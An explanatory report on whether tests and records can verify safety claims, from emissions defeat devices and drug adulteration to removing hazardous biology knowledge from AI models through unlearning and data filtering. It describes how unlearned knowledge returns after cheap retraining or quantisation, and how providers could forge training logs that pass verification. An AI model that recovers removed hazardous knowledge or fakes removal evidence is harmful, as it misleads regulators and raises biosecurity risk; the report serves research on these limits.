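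A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers to expect tests beyond the standard ones. The agency said in its letter, Bunker (2015), *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, that it might use any driving conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use, but did not say which. By January 2017 the new tests had led the EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in some of its diesels.

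### Contaminated heparin

Manufacturers make heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from pig intestines. In late 2007 and early 2008, patients in the United States had sudden severe reactions to it, including dangerous falls in blood pressure. The FDA received reports of dozens of deaths after such reactions, though it could not establish that the drug had caused each one.

The standard test for heparin measured how strongly a sample slowed clotting. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had apparently added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a substance found in animal cartilage. It was much cheaper than heparin and had a similar structure. It also slowed clotting, so the mixture passed the test.

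The test was a sensible way to check whether the drug worked, and the contaminated batches passed it. But testing for a wanted effect cannot rule out unwanted ones. The test was also public, so a forger could find out which property to imitate.

Doctors at a children's hospital in Missouri noticed a cluster of reactions among dialysis patients, which led investigators to the drug. In March 2008 the FDA identified the contaminant with two methods that show what a sample consists of. Nuclear magnetic resonance reveals the structure of molecules from their behaviour in a magnetic field, and capillary electrophoresis separates molecules by how fast they move in an electric field. The body that sets American drug standards added both methods to the required tests that year.

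The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the active ingredient, because it had confused the plant with another with a similar name. An inspection might have revealed how little the plant knew about its suppliers, but not necessarily the contaminant, which probably entered the heparin earlier in the supply chain.

### Melamine in milk

Buyers pay more for milk with more protein, so a dealer who waters milk down has a reason to hide the lost protein. Laboratories usually estimate protein by measuring nitrogen, which is found in protein but not in fat or sugar. Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Melamine Incident* that the common methods cannot distinguish nitrogen in protein from nitrogen in other substances.

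Melamine, a cheap industrial chemical used in plastics and glues, is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight, according to *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening*. Laboratories multiply the nitrogen in milk by 6.38 to get the protein, so one gram of melamine registers as

0.667 × 6.38 ≈ 4.3 grams of protein.

A litre of milk contains roughly 33 grams of protein. If a dealer replaces a tenth of the litre with water, adding less than a gram of melamine restores the protein reading.

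Melamine can cause kidney stones, and the Chinese health ministry eventually counted 294,000 affected children and six deaths. Parents had complained to the dairy company Sanlu by December 2007. Sanlu detected melamine in its products in June 2008 but told the local government only in August, and the provincial government did not find out until 9 September. Investigators then found melamine in infant formula from 22 manufacturers.

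Testing for melamine would have exposed the fraud almost immediately. In one study that Gossner and colleagues cite, 93% of 40 samples of Sanlu powder collected from children's homes contained melamine. Regulators also had reason to test for it, because melamine in pet food had been linked to kidney failure in animals in South Korea in 2004 and the United States in 2007.

But a test for melamine detects only melamine, and fraudsters have also added urea, another nitrogen-rich chemical, as *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder* notes. A more general test separates the protein from the milk first and measures only the nitrogen in that part. This takes longer, but it works against adulterants nobody has thought of yet, provided they do not separate out with the protein.

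### What 300 clean trials can show

Even when testers measure the right thing, the number of tests limits what they can conclude. Suppose they run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons who have never had a particular complication, and say it works when there are more than 30 cases. After 300 clean trials, a tester can exclude only failure rates above about 1%. For the flight software that Butler and Finelli considered, excluding rates above one in a billion would take three billion clean missions.

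The calculation assumes that the tester would recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical studies, advises that when a study finds no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Even if 300 contaminated batches of heparin had all passed the clotting test, the results would have revealed nothing about the contaminant.

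The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Three hundred runs of the EPA's city test on a Jetta without a failure would have shown, correctly, that it failed that test less than 1% of the time. But the Jetta's emissions were far above the limit on all five of the California routes.

A maker who knows the test can create this gap deliberately, as Volkswagen did. The certifier can respond by drawing the test conditions at random from real use and keeping them secret. The trials then resemble what ordinary customers will experience, and the rule of three is useful again.

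Random testing is not enough if someone is searching for the product's weak point. Suppose a product fails under one condition in a thousand. The chance that 300 random trials all miss that condition is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. An ordinary user faces a 0.1% risk at each use, which may be acceptable. But an attacker who can try all thousand conditions will find the bad one, and can then cause the failure every time. The attacker's chance of success depends on whether a weak point exists and how hard it is to find, and the average failure rate measures neither. Testers can search for weak points themselves, but if they find none, the rule of three does not limit what a more skilful attacker might find. This is one reason tests of AI models can miss knowledge that a model still holds.

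### Which tests would have caught the earlier defects?

In each of the five earlier cases, some check on the product itself would probably have exposed at least part of the problem. The costs below are rough judgements.

| Case | Check | Cost | What the tester needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Give airline pilots a false sensor reading in a simulator, with all the alarms it sets off | Small compared with developing an airliner | That one bad sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly |
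| Enron | Calculate what the Raptors could pay if Enron's shares fell | Some accountants' time | What the Raptors owned |
| Wirecard | Ask the bank for the balance | Almost nothing | Which bank supposedly held the money |
| Ranbaxy | Test drugs bought from pharmacies, and repeat some bioequivalence studies | Low for laboratory tests, high for studies on volunteers | Which of several hundred products to test first |
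| PIP | Buy implants and compare their gel with NuSil's | Low | Which gel the design specified |

Wirecard and PIP best support the case for testing the product without examining the paperwork. EY needed only the name of the bank to check Wirecard's cash, and a laboratory analysing PIP's implants needed only the design file and a sample of the approved gel. The choice of test still mattered, because PIP's own gel was at least 90% silicone oil and would have passed a test that checked only for silicone.

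Testing Ranbaxy's tablets from a pharmacy would have shown whether they degraded too early, as the FDA's test of Sotret did, but not whether the company had invented its bioequivalence data. Repeating those studies for every product would have been very expensive, but Thakur's account of where the fabrication had occurred would have helped the FDA choose which ones to repeat.

The case for testing without process knowledge is weakest for the 737 MAX. Airlines flew it for more than a year before the first crash, and test flights with working sensors would not have revealed the danger. Only someone who knew how MCAS used its sensor could have designed a simulator session that revealed it. Boeing's engineers knew this, but their sessions left out the false sensor reading and the alarms it would trigger.

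Enron's case is different because Andersen already knew what the Raptors owned and could have done the calculation. However, no calculation would have revealed an unwritten promise to buy back the stake in the Brazilian power plant.

Process evidence is therefore valuable partly because it shows a tester where to look. The EPA's rules were meant to work this way. Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that manufacturers had to describe and justify every feature that changed how the emission controls worked. If Volkswagen had described its software honestly, the EPA would have refused the certificate or known which driving conditions to test.

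The weakness is that the maker writes the description. Volkswagen's left out the software, and Boeing's made MCAS sound routine. A certifier who bases every test on the maker's description may miss what it omits, so some tests should not depend on it at all. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors of AI companies be able to set their own measures instead of only validating the company's, and that they protect their criteria against gaming.

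Roadside sensors in Colorado, which measured the exhaust of passing cars, had recorded Volkswagen's abnormal emissions before the West Virginia study alerted the EPA. Taking these measurements required no knowledge of the software or suspicion of the company. But analysts recognised the anomaly only in retrospect. The EPA told its inspector general that it used such data only occasionally because there was so much of it, its quality was uncertain and preparing it took resources.

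## If a removal pipeline is followed exactly, is the knowledge gone?

A developer could follow a removal plan exactly, keep an honest log and still end up with a model that holds the knowledge, because the process was ineffective. Many researchers have carried out a removal themselves and then tested the result. Unlearning has mostly suppressed knowledge instead of removing it, though newer methods do much better on the usual test. Data filtering leaves real gaps in a model's knowledge, but someone who has the missing data and can retrain the model can sometimes fill them for less than $100.

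### How an honest pipeline can fail

A removal pipeline usually has five steps. The developer defines the unwanted subject, finds the data about it, filters out that data or applies unlearning, tests the model, and releases it.

To remove "dangerous biology" from a model, a developer needs a definition that software can apply, and that definition may be too narrow. In *Deep Ignorance*, a large study of data filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions cover topics related to biological weapons and serve as a harmless stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to settle where acceptable knowledge ends, which a developer with a real product would have to do. A definition may also be too narrow if it covers only one language. *A Survey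 on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others.

To find the data to remove, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software searched the training data for those terms. About 91% of the training documents contained too few of them to need further review and went straight into the training set. A classifier, a small program trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then review the rest. A document that explained something dangerous in everyday words could have passed the search and would have been correctly logged as checked.

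Developers rarely publish this much detail. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies reported filtering their data, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content, and says future filtering will include detecting "individual harms". Even if all of this is accurate, it gives no reason to think the model lacks knowledge of pathogens.

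Glarou and Jaggi point out in *DETER* (2026) that even a filter that finds every document on a subject can leave some of the knowledge behind, because permitted text may teach it too. A textbook on human physiology, for instance, teaches some medicine. With unlearning, the main error at this step is mistaking suppression for removal.

Tests of the model can mislead in both directions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. A model could therefore score well above chance without knowing any biology. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, notes that a model may fail to produce an answer but still rate it as highly probable. A tester who looks only at what the model writes would record that as a successful removal.

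Finally, the developer may change the model between the test and the release. Many developers compress their models by storing the parameters less precisely (quantisation). *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reports that this can bring back knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed. The proposed explanation is that unlearning methods change the parameters very little, to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can cancel such small changes. If the developer tested the model before compressing it, the test report would accurately describe a different model from the one people use.

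### Knowledge that remained and knowledge taught again

If knowledge of a removed subject reappears after further training, the removal may have failed and left the knowledge in the model, or the further training may have taught it again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two explanations. They took facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked it about the remaining fifth. Since the retraining could not teach the held-out facts, any that the model got right beyond lucky guesses must have been hidden in it. They measured this with

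recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every tested method that did little damage to the model's other knowledge. The rate includes lucky guesses, so if the original model got 60% of four-option questions right, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 25/60, or about 42%. 88% is far above that, so most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

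Deeb and Roger found that unlearning looked more robust when they tested it on invented birthdays they had just taught the model. A developer who checks a method on planted facts may therefore overestimate how well it removes older knowledge.

Comparing the unlearned model with one that never had the data can also separate the explanations. Siddiqui et al. (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, retrained a model from scratch without the data they wanted it to forget. Further training revived the knowledge in models treated with many unlearning methods, but the retrained model's accuracy on that data stayed at 50% under the same training. This is good evidence that the unlearned models had kept something from the data.

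Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give an example of hidden knowledge that is simple enough to calculate. Their model is a single number that starts at zero. Each training example moves it a fraction η of the way towards that example's label. One example contains a secret, with a label of +1 or −1, and all the others are harmless, with a label of 0. If the model trains on k harmless examples after the secret one, it ends at

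±η(1 − η)ᵏ.

With η = 0.1 and k = 100, this is about ±0.0000027. The model's answer is practically zero, as if it had never been trained on the secret, but its sign still reveals the secret exactly.

Rosati and colleagues also construct a model that contains no information about the target and can still learn it in a single training step. Quick relearning therefore does not prove that the knowledge had remained, so a relearning test needs a comparison with a model that lacks it.

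Many published tests are less careful. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some tests give the model so much new information that they reteach it the subject, and that many rely on misleading correlations, which can make removal look better or worse than it is. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, only 40–47% of the multiple-choice answers that models recovered appeared genuine when someone read the full responses, which is another reason to be cautious about recovery figures. The rest had contradictory reasoning or were garbled.

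A regulator worried about weapons may care about both kinds of recovery, especially with an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Such a model can be dangerous if outsiders can easily teach it the missing subject, even if the developer removed everything it promised to.

### What newer unlearning methods changed

In 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offered an explanation for why retraining reverses unlearning so easily. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers. Most of the variation in these lists runs along a few directions that many texts share. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly moves the numbers along these shared directions, and that retraining moves them back, often by more than 90%. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining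 reverses along one direction is approximately

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which ignores the shared directions when it calculates how to change the model. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's method of holding out a fifth of the facts. They also combined it with CIR, a technique from 2025 that removes the shared directions from each update to the model. The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on the held-out facts, before and after retraining on the others. Random guessing would score about 25%.

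| Subject | Original model | Older unlearning method | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (WMDP-Bio) | 64.0% | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Hacking (WMDP-Cyber) | 57.6% | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 27.0%, then 51.5% | 32.7%, then 39.4% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

This is a large improvement on the methods of 2024, and the model lost little of its general knowledge. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, since MCU made only a small difference when Xiao and colleagues added it to the older method without CIR.

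The result still does not prove removal. Xiao and colleagues mainly tested retraining, and they leave compression and manipulative prompts for future work. They also designed MCU to make changes that retraining does not easily reverse, so the knowledge may be gone, or it may remain in a form that this test detects poorly. Deeb and Roger had already warned that measuring how quickly a model relearns works poorly against methods designed to make retraining harder.

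In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to the middle of that year. They distinguish suppression, a weakening of the knowledge's internal traces, and true forgetting, which is equivalent to retraining without the data. None of the types of method they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

Unlearning can also change a model in ways that the usual tests do not measure. One common method pushes the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used different directions to produce two versions of a model. Both scored about 25% on the hazardous questions, and their general knowledge was similar. But one version correctly classified 94% of negative sentences, and the other only 55%. A certifier who saw only the scores for hazardous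 and general knowledge would have missed this difference.

### Filtering a language model's training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Each model trained on 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough of the listed terms, about 8% of the total.

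The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on a harder version of the biology test in which a model cannot compare the possible answers.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology test, but it quickly undid a suppression method called circuit breaking. This is some of the best evidence that filtering left real gaps in the models' knowledge, because unrelated training can revive hidden knowledge but cannot supply missing facts.

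O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a later study, estimates that one such training run costs about $50 in computing. Good data may be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material could be harder still to assemble.

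The filtered models could also use knowledge they lacked if it was supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstracts. Filtering may therefore do little to limit a model that can search the web. But such a model may not help an attacker much, because the attacker could run the same search.

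Rosati and colleagues retested two of the models and questioned whether filtering had caused the resistance. After brief training on WMDP-Bio questions, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of them correctly and the filtered model 58.5%. The researchers then rewrote the filtered model's parameters in a form that did not change its answers. After the same training, the rewritten model reached 69.3%. They concluded that filtering may provide little or no resistance.

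That conclusion seems too strong. On questions not used in training, the rewritten model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, but the difference is uncertain because each had only three runs. The runs were also much shorter than those of O'Brien and colleagues. But Rosati and colleagues were able to slow the unfiltered model in a similar way, until it learned more slowly than the filtered one. A developer could therefore make a model look resistant in this kind of test without removing any data.

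Glarou and Jaggi found much less resistance in smaller models. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text, and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. They then measured how much text from PubMed, a database of medical research, each filtered model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book.

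This may not contradict the results for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting the text of medical papers partly by learning their style and vocabulary, which is probably easier than learning to answer specialised questions.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger treatment. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. A common unlearning method applied after training increased the amount by less than half. The stronger treatment also made the model somewhat worse at biology and general knowledge. Despite the large increase, 2.1 million tokens is still a small amount of text for retraining a model.

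### Filtering protein models

Viral proteins are easier to find than dangerous passages in ordinary text, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. Maiwald and colleagues used these records to study filtering in protein sequence models, training models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

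The effect of removal depended on the definition used. The strictest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, and it increased the 650-million-parameter model's errors on viral proteins 1.6 times as much. Narrower filters affected the model's performance on the virus families they removed but had little effect on other families.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In a test of predicting the effects of mutations, it significantly reduced performance on viral proteins only in the models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. At 3 billion, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements fell by an average of 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed for non-viral ones. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, and for some other viral families it was close to zero. An accurate log would show that the developer had removed all these families, but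 not how little the removal affected performance on some of them.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had withheld. The largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after about $47 to $79 of computing. The 650-million-parameter model needed about $15 by the same calculation. No model needed more than 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in its original training. These costs exclude finding the data, but most of it is public.

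This recovery shows that a model with good general knowledge of proteins can learn about one more group with few resources. It does not show that the removal had failed, since the retraining supplied the missing proteins. Larger models took more resources to retrain, so retraining might become a real obstacle at much larger sizes, though Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

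Training on permitted data also restored part of the performance lost to filtering. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model improved too and remained ahead.

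### Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learns from DNA sequences, with versions of up to 40 billion parameters. Its developers documented the kind of exclusion a certifier might want to see, writing that they had "excluded genomic sequences from viruses that infect eukaryotic hosts", a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Their own tests were consistent with this statement, because Evo 2 was worse at predicting sequences from those viruses than from viruses that infect bacteria.

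Other developers of biological models have voluntarily left out virus data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). But if the data is still on the web, other people can add it back.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, using the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became much better at predicting those genomes. It improved less on 12 others left out of the training, and that improvement was not significantly greater than the improvement from training on viruses that infect bacteria.

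The researchers also tested whether the retrained model could identify mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 escape antibodies. The model had never trained on that virus. It scored 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect result is 1, so the retraining restored some ability. But the model remained much worse than an existing specialised tool, which scored 0.8.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined how far such retraining carries over from one virus to another. Within a genus, a group of closely related species, training on some species gave Evo 2 normal performance on a species left out of the training, in less than an hour on a single processor. Between genera, performance improved little or not at all, even after far more training. This suggests that the model was mainly learning from the new data.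 If retraining had uncovered general knowledge of viruses hidden in Evo 2, performance should have improved more widely.

Such retraining also takes less technical skill than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that someone with no expertise in biology reversed Evo 2's exclusion in a weekend using an AI coding agent. GovAI considers the actual risk of misuse most likely low.

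Wei and colleagues obtained one result without retraining Evo 2, so it is harder to attribute to the model learning something new. They fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal numbers and used it to predict the effects of viral mutations and how deadly some viruses were. The predictions were about as good as those from a model trained without a filter. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of the research, says that in some cases dangerous knowledge was "never truly gone in the first place".

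The statistical model needed some measured examples, so not all of the knowledge came from Evo 2. Evo 2 may have learned general rules about genes and proteins from the permitted genomes, and many of those rules also apply to viruses. The result therefore does not mean that the developers left viral genomes in the training data by mistake. If Evo 2 did learn this way, a certifier could not work out how much it can predict about the excluded genomes, even from a complete and accurate list of them.

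## Can a developer's records prove that removal took place?

The researchers who tested filtering and unlearning carried out the removals themselves, so they knew that the steps in their logs had happened. A regulator usually has only the company's word. Since 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has accepted sworn statements from companies. Developers could keep much more detailed records, but even a log that passes every check can be false about a particular item of data.

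### Sworn statements of deletion

The FTC (2021) accused Everalbum, which ran the photo app Ever, of misleading users by saying it would use face recognition only if they turned it on, when it had turned it on automatically for most of them. The FTC also alleged that the company had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, which included photos of their faces. The company then had to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury.

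In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted almost identical terms for models trained on children's data from its Kurbo app. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022), by the law firm Wiley, quotes the terms. In December 2023 an FTC order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete customers' photos and any models derived from them, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The FTC also required Rite Aid's chief executive to certify compliance every year. It required independent assessments too, but of the company's information security programme.

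A sworn statement is stronger evidence than an ordinary assurance because lying in it is a crime. The FTC's order also required Everalbum to keep all the records needed to show compliance, hand them over within ten days of a written request, and allow interviews with any staff who agreed to them. But the order did not specify any test of the company's models or any outside search for remaining copies, so in effect the FTC relied on the company's own declaration.

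An honest signatory can also be wrong if they don't know about every model that used the data, including abandoned experiments, backup copies and models that engineers built from an affected one. Deletion also destroys evidence. Nobody can test a deleted model, and once the photos are deleted, it is hard to check the company's other models for traces of them.

A case from 2026 shows how little the FTC may receive. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. On 7 April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai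 of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and that derived models may survive elsewhere.

Such orders may become rarer. At a conference in March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

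### How different data can produce the same model

When a developer uses unlearning instead of deleting the whole model, an auditor still has a model to examine. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that examining it cannot settle whether the developer removed a particular item. Their argument starts from how training works:

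1. A developer trains a model in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average change.
2. Only the average affects the model. Two different batches can have the same average, or averages so close that rounding hides the difference.
3. Suppose a model learned from a certain photograph. For each step that used it, there may be another batch, without the photograph, that would have changed the model in almost exactly the same way.
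4. A training history made up of those other batches leads to the same parameters without ever using the photograph.

In symbols, a step with b examples changes the parameters from w to

w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b)/b,

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i, which measures how the error on that example changes with the parameters, and η sets the size of the step. If a model had one parameter, a batch with gradients of 3 and −1 would have the same effect as a batch with gradients of 2 and 0, since both average 1. A real model has far more parameters, and a substitute batch has to match on all of them at once. Thudi and colleagues nevertheless found close enough substitutes for standard models and datasets.

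The final parameters therefore cannot show whether the developer used the photograph. Neither can checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, because the same sequence of checkpoints could have come from training with or without the photograph. A developer could leave the model unchanged and claim to have unlearned the photograph.

A more detailed record, called a *proof of learning*, also lists the batch and settings used at each step. An auditor can load one checkpoint, repeat the next step with the listed batch, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies. A match shows that the step is plausible, but the results can also match when the log lists a different batch from the one the developer used.

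Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it used. The developer has to show that the procedure would remove an item's influence if carried out correctly, and it has to give outsiders evidence that it did so. Retraining from scratch without the item meets the first requirement almost by definition, but the evidence for outsiders is harder to provide.

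This argument supports process evidence better than any of the earlier cases did. No analysis of a model can determine which of two possible histories is real, whereas a laboratory could identify PIP's gel by analysing an implant. But the argument also shows why trusting the developer's log is dangerous, since every step in a false log may pass verification. EY could have tested Wirecard's documents by writing to a bank, but normally no outsider holds a separate record of how a model was trained.

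Thudi and colleagues' way of constructing a false log may not be practical. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call it unrealistic in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. But they and other researchers have shown that dishonest providers can satisfy existing verification methods while keeping information they claim to have removed.

### Removing one photograph or a whole subject

The problem is most serious for individual items, because whether a model learned from a certain photograph depends on how it was trained, and two models with identical parameters can have different training histories. Those models would still have the same abilities, so a regulator worried about pathogens can test what a model can do, however imperfectly, without knowing its history.

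Substitution also has different implications when the removed material is a whole subject. If batches without any pathogen papers could reproduce the effect of the pathogen papers at every step, the permitted documents could teach the model the subject on their own, and the model would be equally dangerous whether the log was true or false.

Thudi and colleagues' result still matters to this regulator. Tests of behaviour can miss suppressed knowledge, so the regulator may also want assurance that the pathogen papers never entered the training data. That is also a claim about the past, and the developer's log is weak evidence for it for the same reason.

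Honest removal also takes more computation for a whole subject than for a single photograph. Xue and colleagues describe a method called SISA, which reduces the computation needed for retraining by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the results. With 20 equal parts, a developer could remove one photograph by retraining a single model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. Papers on a whole subject would probably be spread across all 20 parts, so the developer would have to retrain all 20 models.

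### Examining the model's internal state

An auditor can also look for signs of unlearning in the model's answers or its parameters. Xue and colleagues cite evidence that the same model can pass one of these checks and fail another. A provider could therefore report only the check that the model passed, much as a drug laboratory can repeat a test until a batch passes.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, object to relying on answers because the provider controls them. They propose examining the numbers that the model calculates on the way to an answer. The auditor runs the original model and the supposedly unlearned one on the deleted items, and measures how much has changed in four respects:

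- which internal units are active, and which respond most strongly
- the direction of the resulting list of numbers, treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions
- which other examples have the most similar numbers
- how closely examples with the same label surround the deleted item, compared with what is normal for that model

Any update changes a model somewhat, so the auditor takes the same measurements on an equal number of items that the developer was allowed to keep. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the labels "deleted" and "kept" to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. A model passes if the change on the deleted items is unusually large in at least two of the four measurements.

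The method was right 98.9% of the time when the request covered a whole class of images, such as all the pictures of one person, and 94.9% of the time when it covered individual images. The fakes gave the answers expected of an unlearned model, but the internal calculations that held the original knowledge had not changed. The method rejected more than 99% of these fakes.

These are good results, but the main experiments used image classifiers, which only assign a label to a picture. Knowledge can appear in a language model's output in many more ways. The method also detects change rather than removal, and a model's internal state can change a great deal while the knowledge remains recoverable. An honest developer might also fail the test. If two users uploaded the same photograph and only one asked for its removal, a model retrained without that user's copy would probably respond to the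 picture much as before.

The method is easier to use than many others because the auditor does not need the training log or direct access to the parameters. The auditor still needs both models and has to trust the system that runs them and reports the internal numbers. Zhou and colleagues do not settle how to confirm that the model being examined is the one the provider's customers use.

### Committing to the log in advance

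A developer can produce a false log of this kind by writing it after training and choosing which batches appear in it. A *committed log* prevents later rewriting. During training, the developer calculates a short fingerprint, called a *hash*, from each entry and deposits it with an outsider. If anyone changes the entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. Each fingerprint can also incorporate the previous one, so that nobody can drop an entry without detection. A backdated procedure that Ranbaxy's staff had made look old in a steam room would not have matched a fingerprint deposited months earlier.

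A developer can still choose convenient batches before committing to the log. An outsider could prevent this by waiting until the developer has committed to the full list of documents, then supplying the random number that determines the order of the data.

Fingerprints take up little space, but checkpoints take up a lot. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 14 gigabytes. Saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 1.4 million gigabytes. Saving it every hundredth step would reduce this to 14,000 gigabytes, but the auditor would then have to repeat 100 steps to get from one checkpoint to the next. Repeating steps exactly also requires saving some of the training program's running totals, which can take up more space than the model.

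The developer has to set all this up before training, so it does not help with existing models. A commitment proves only that an entry existed by a certain date, and the entry may have been false from the start. A fingerprint also does not show whether a list of documents includes pathogen papers, so someone still has to read or search the documents.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

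Some processors have a protected area in which a program can run without interference from the machine's owner. The processor can then sign an *attestation*, a statement that identifies the program and the data it used. Zhang and colleagues describe one proposal that applies such hardware to unlearning and another that uses cryptographic proofs, which let an auditor confirm a calculation without repeating it. Either approach can eliminate the tolerance for rounding differences, which makes forgery harder.

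Even with exact arithmetic, the auditor would need control over how the developer selects the data, because Zhang and colleagues' results include the case in which every step reproduces perfectly. An attestation also can show only that a filter ran, not that it works.

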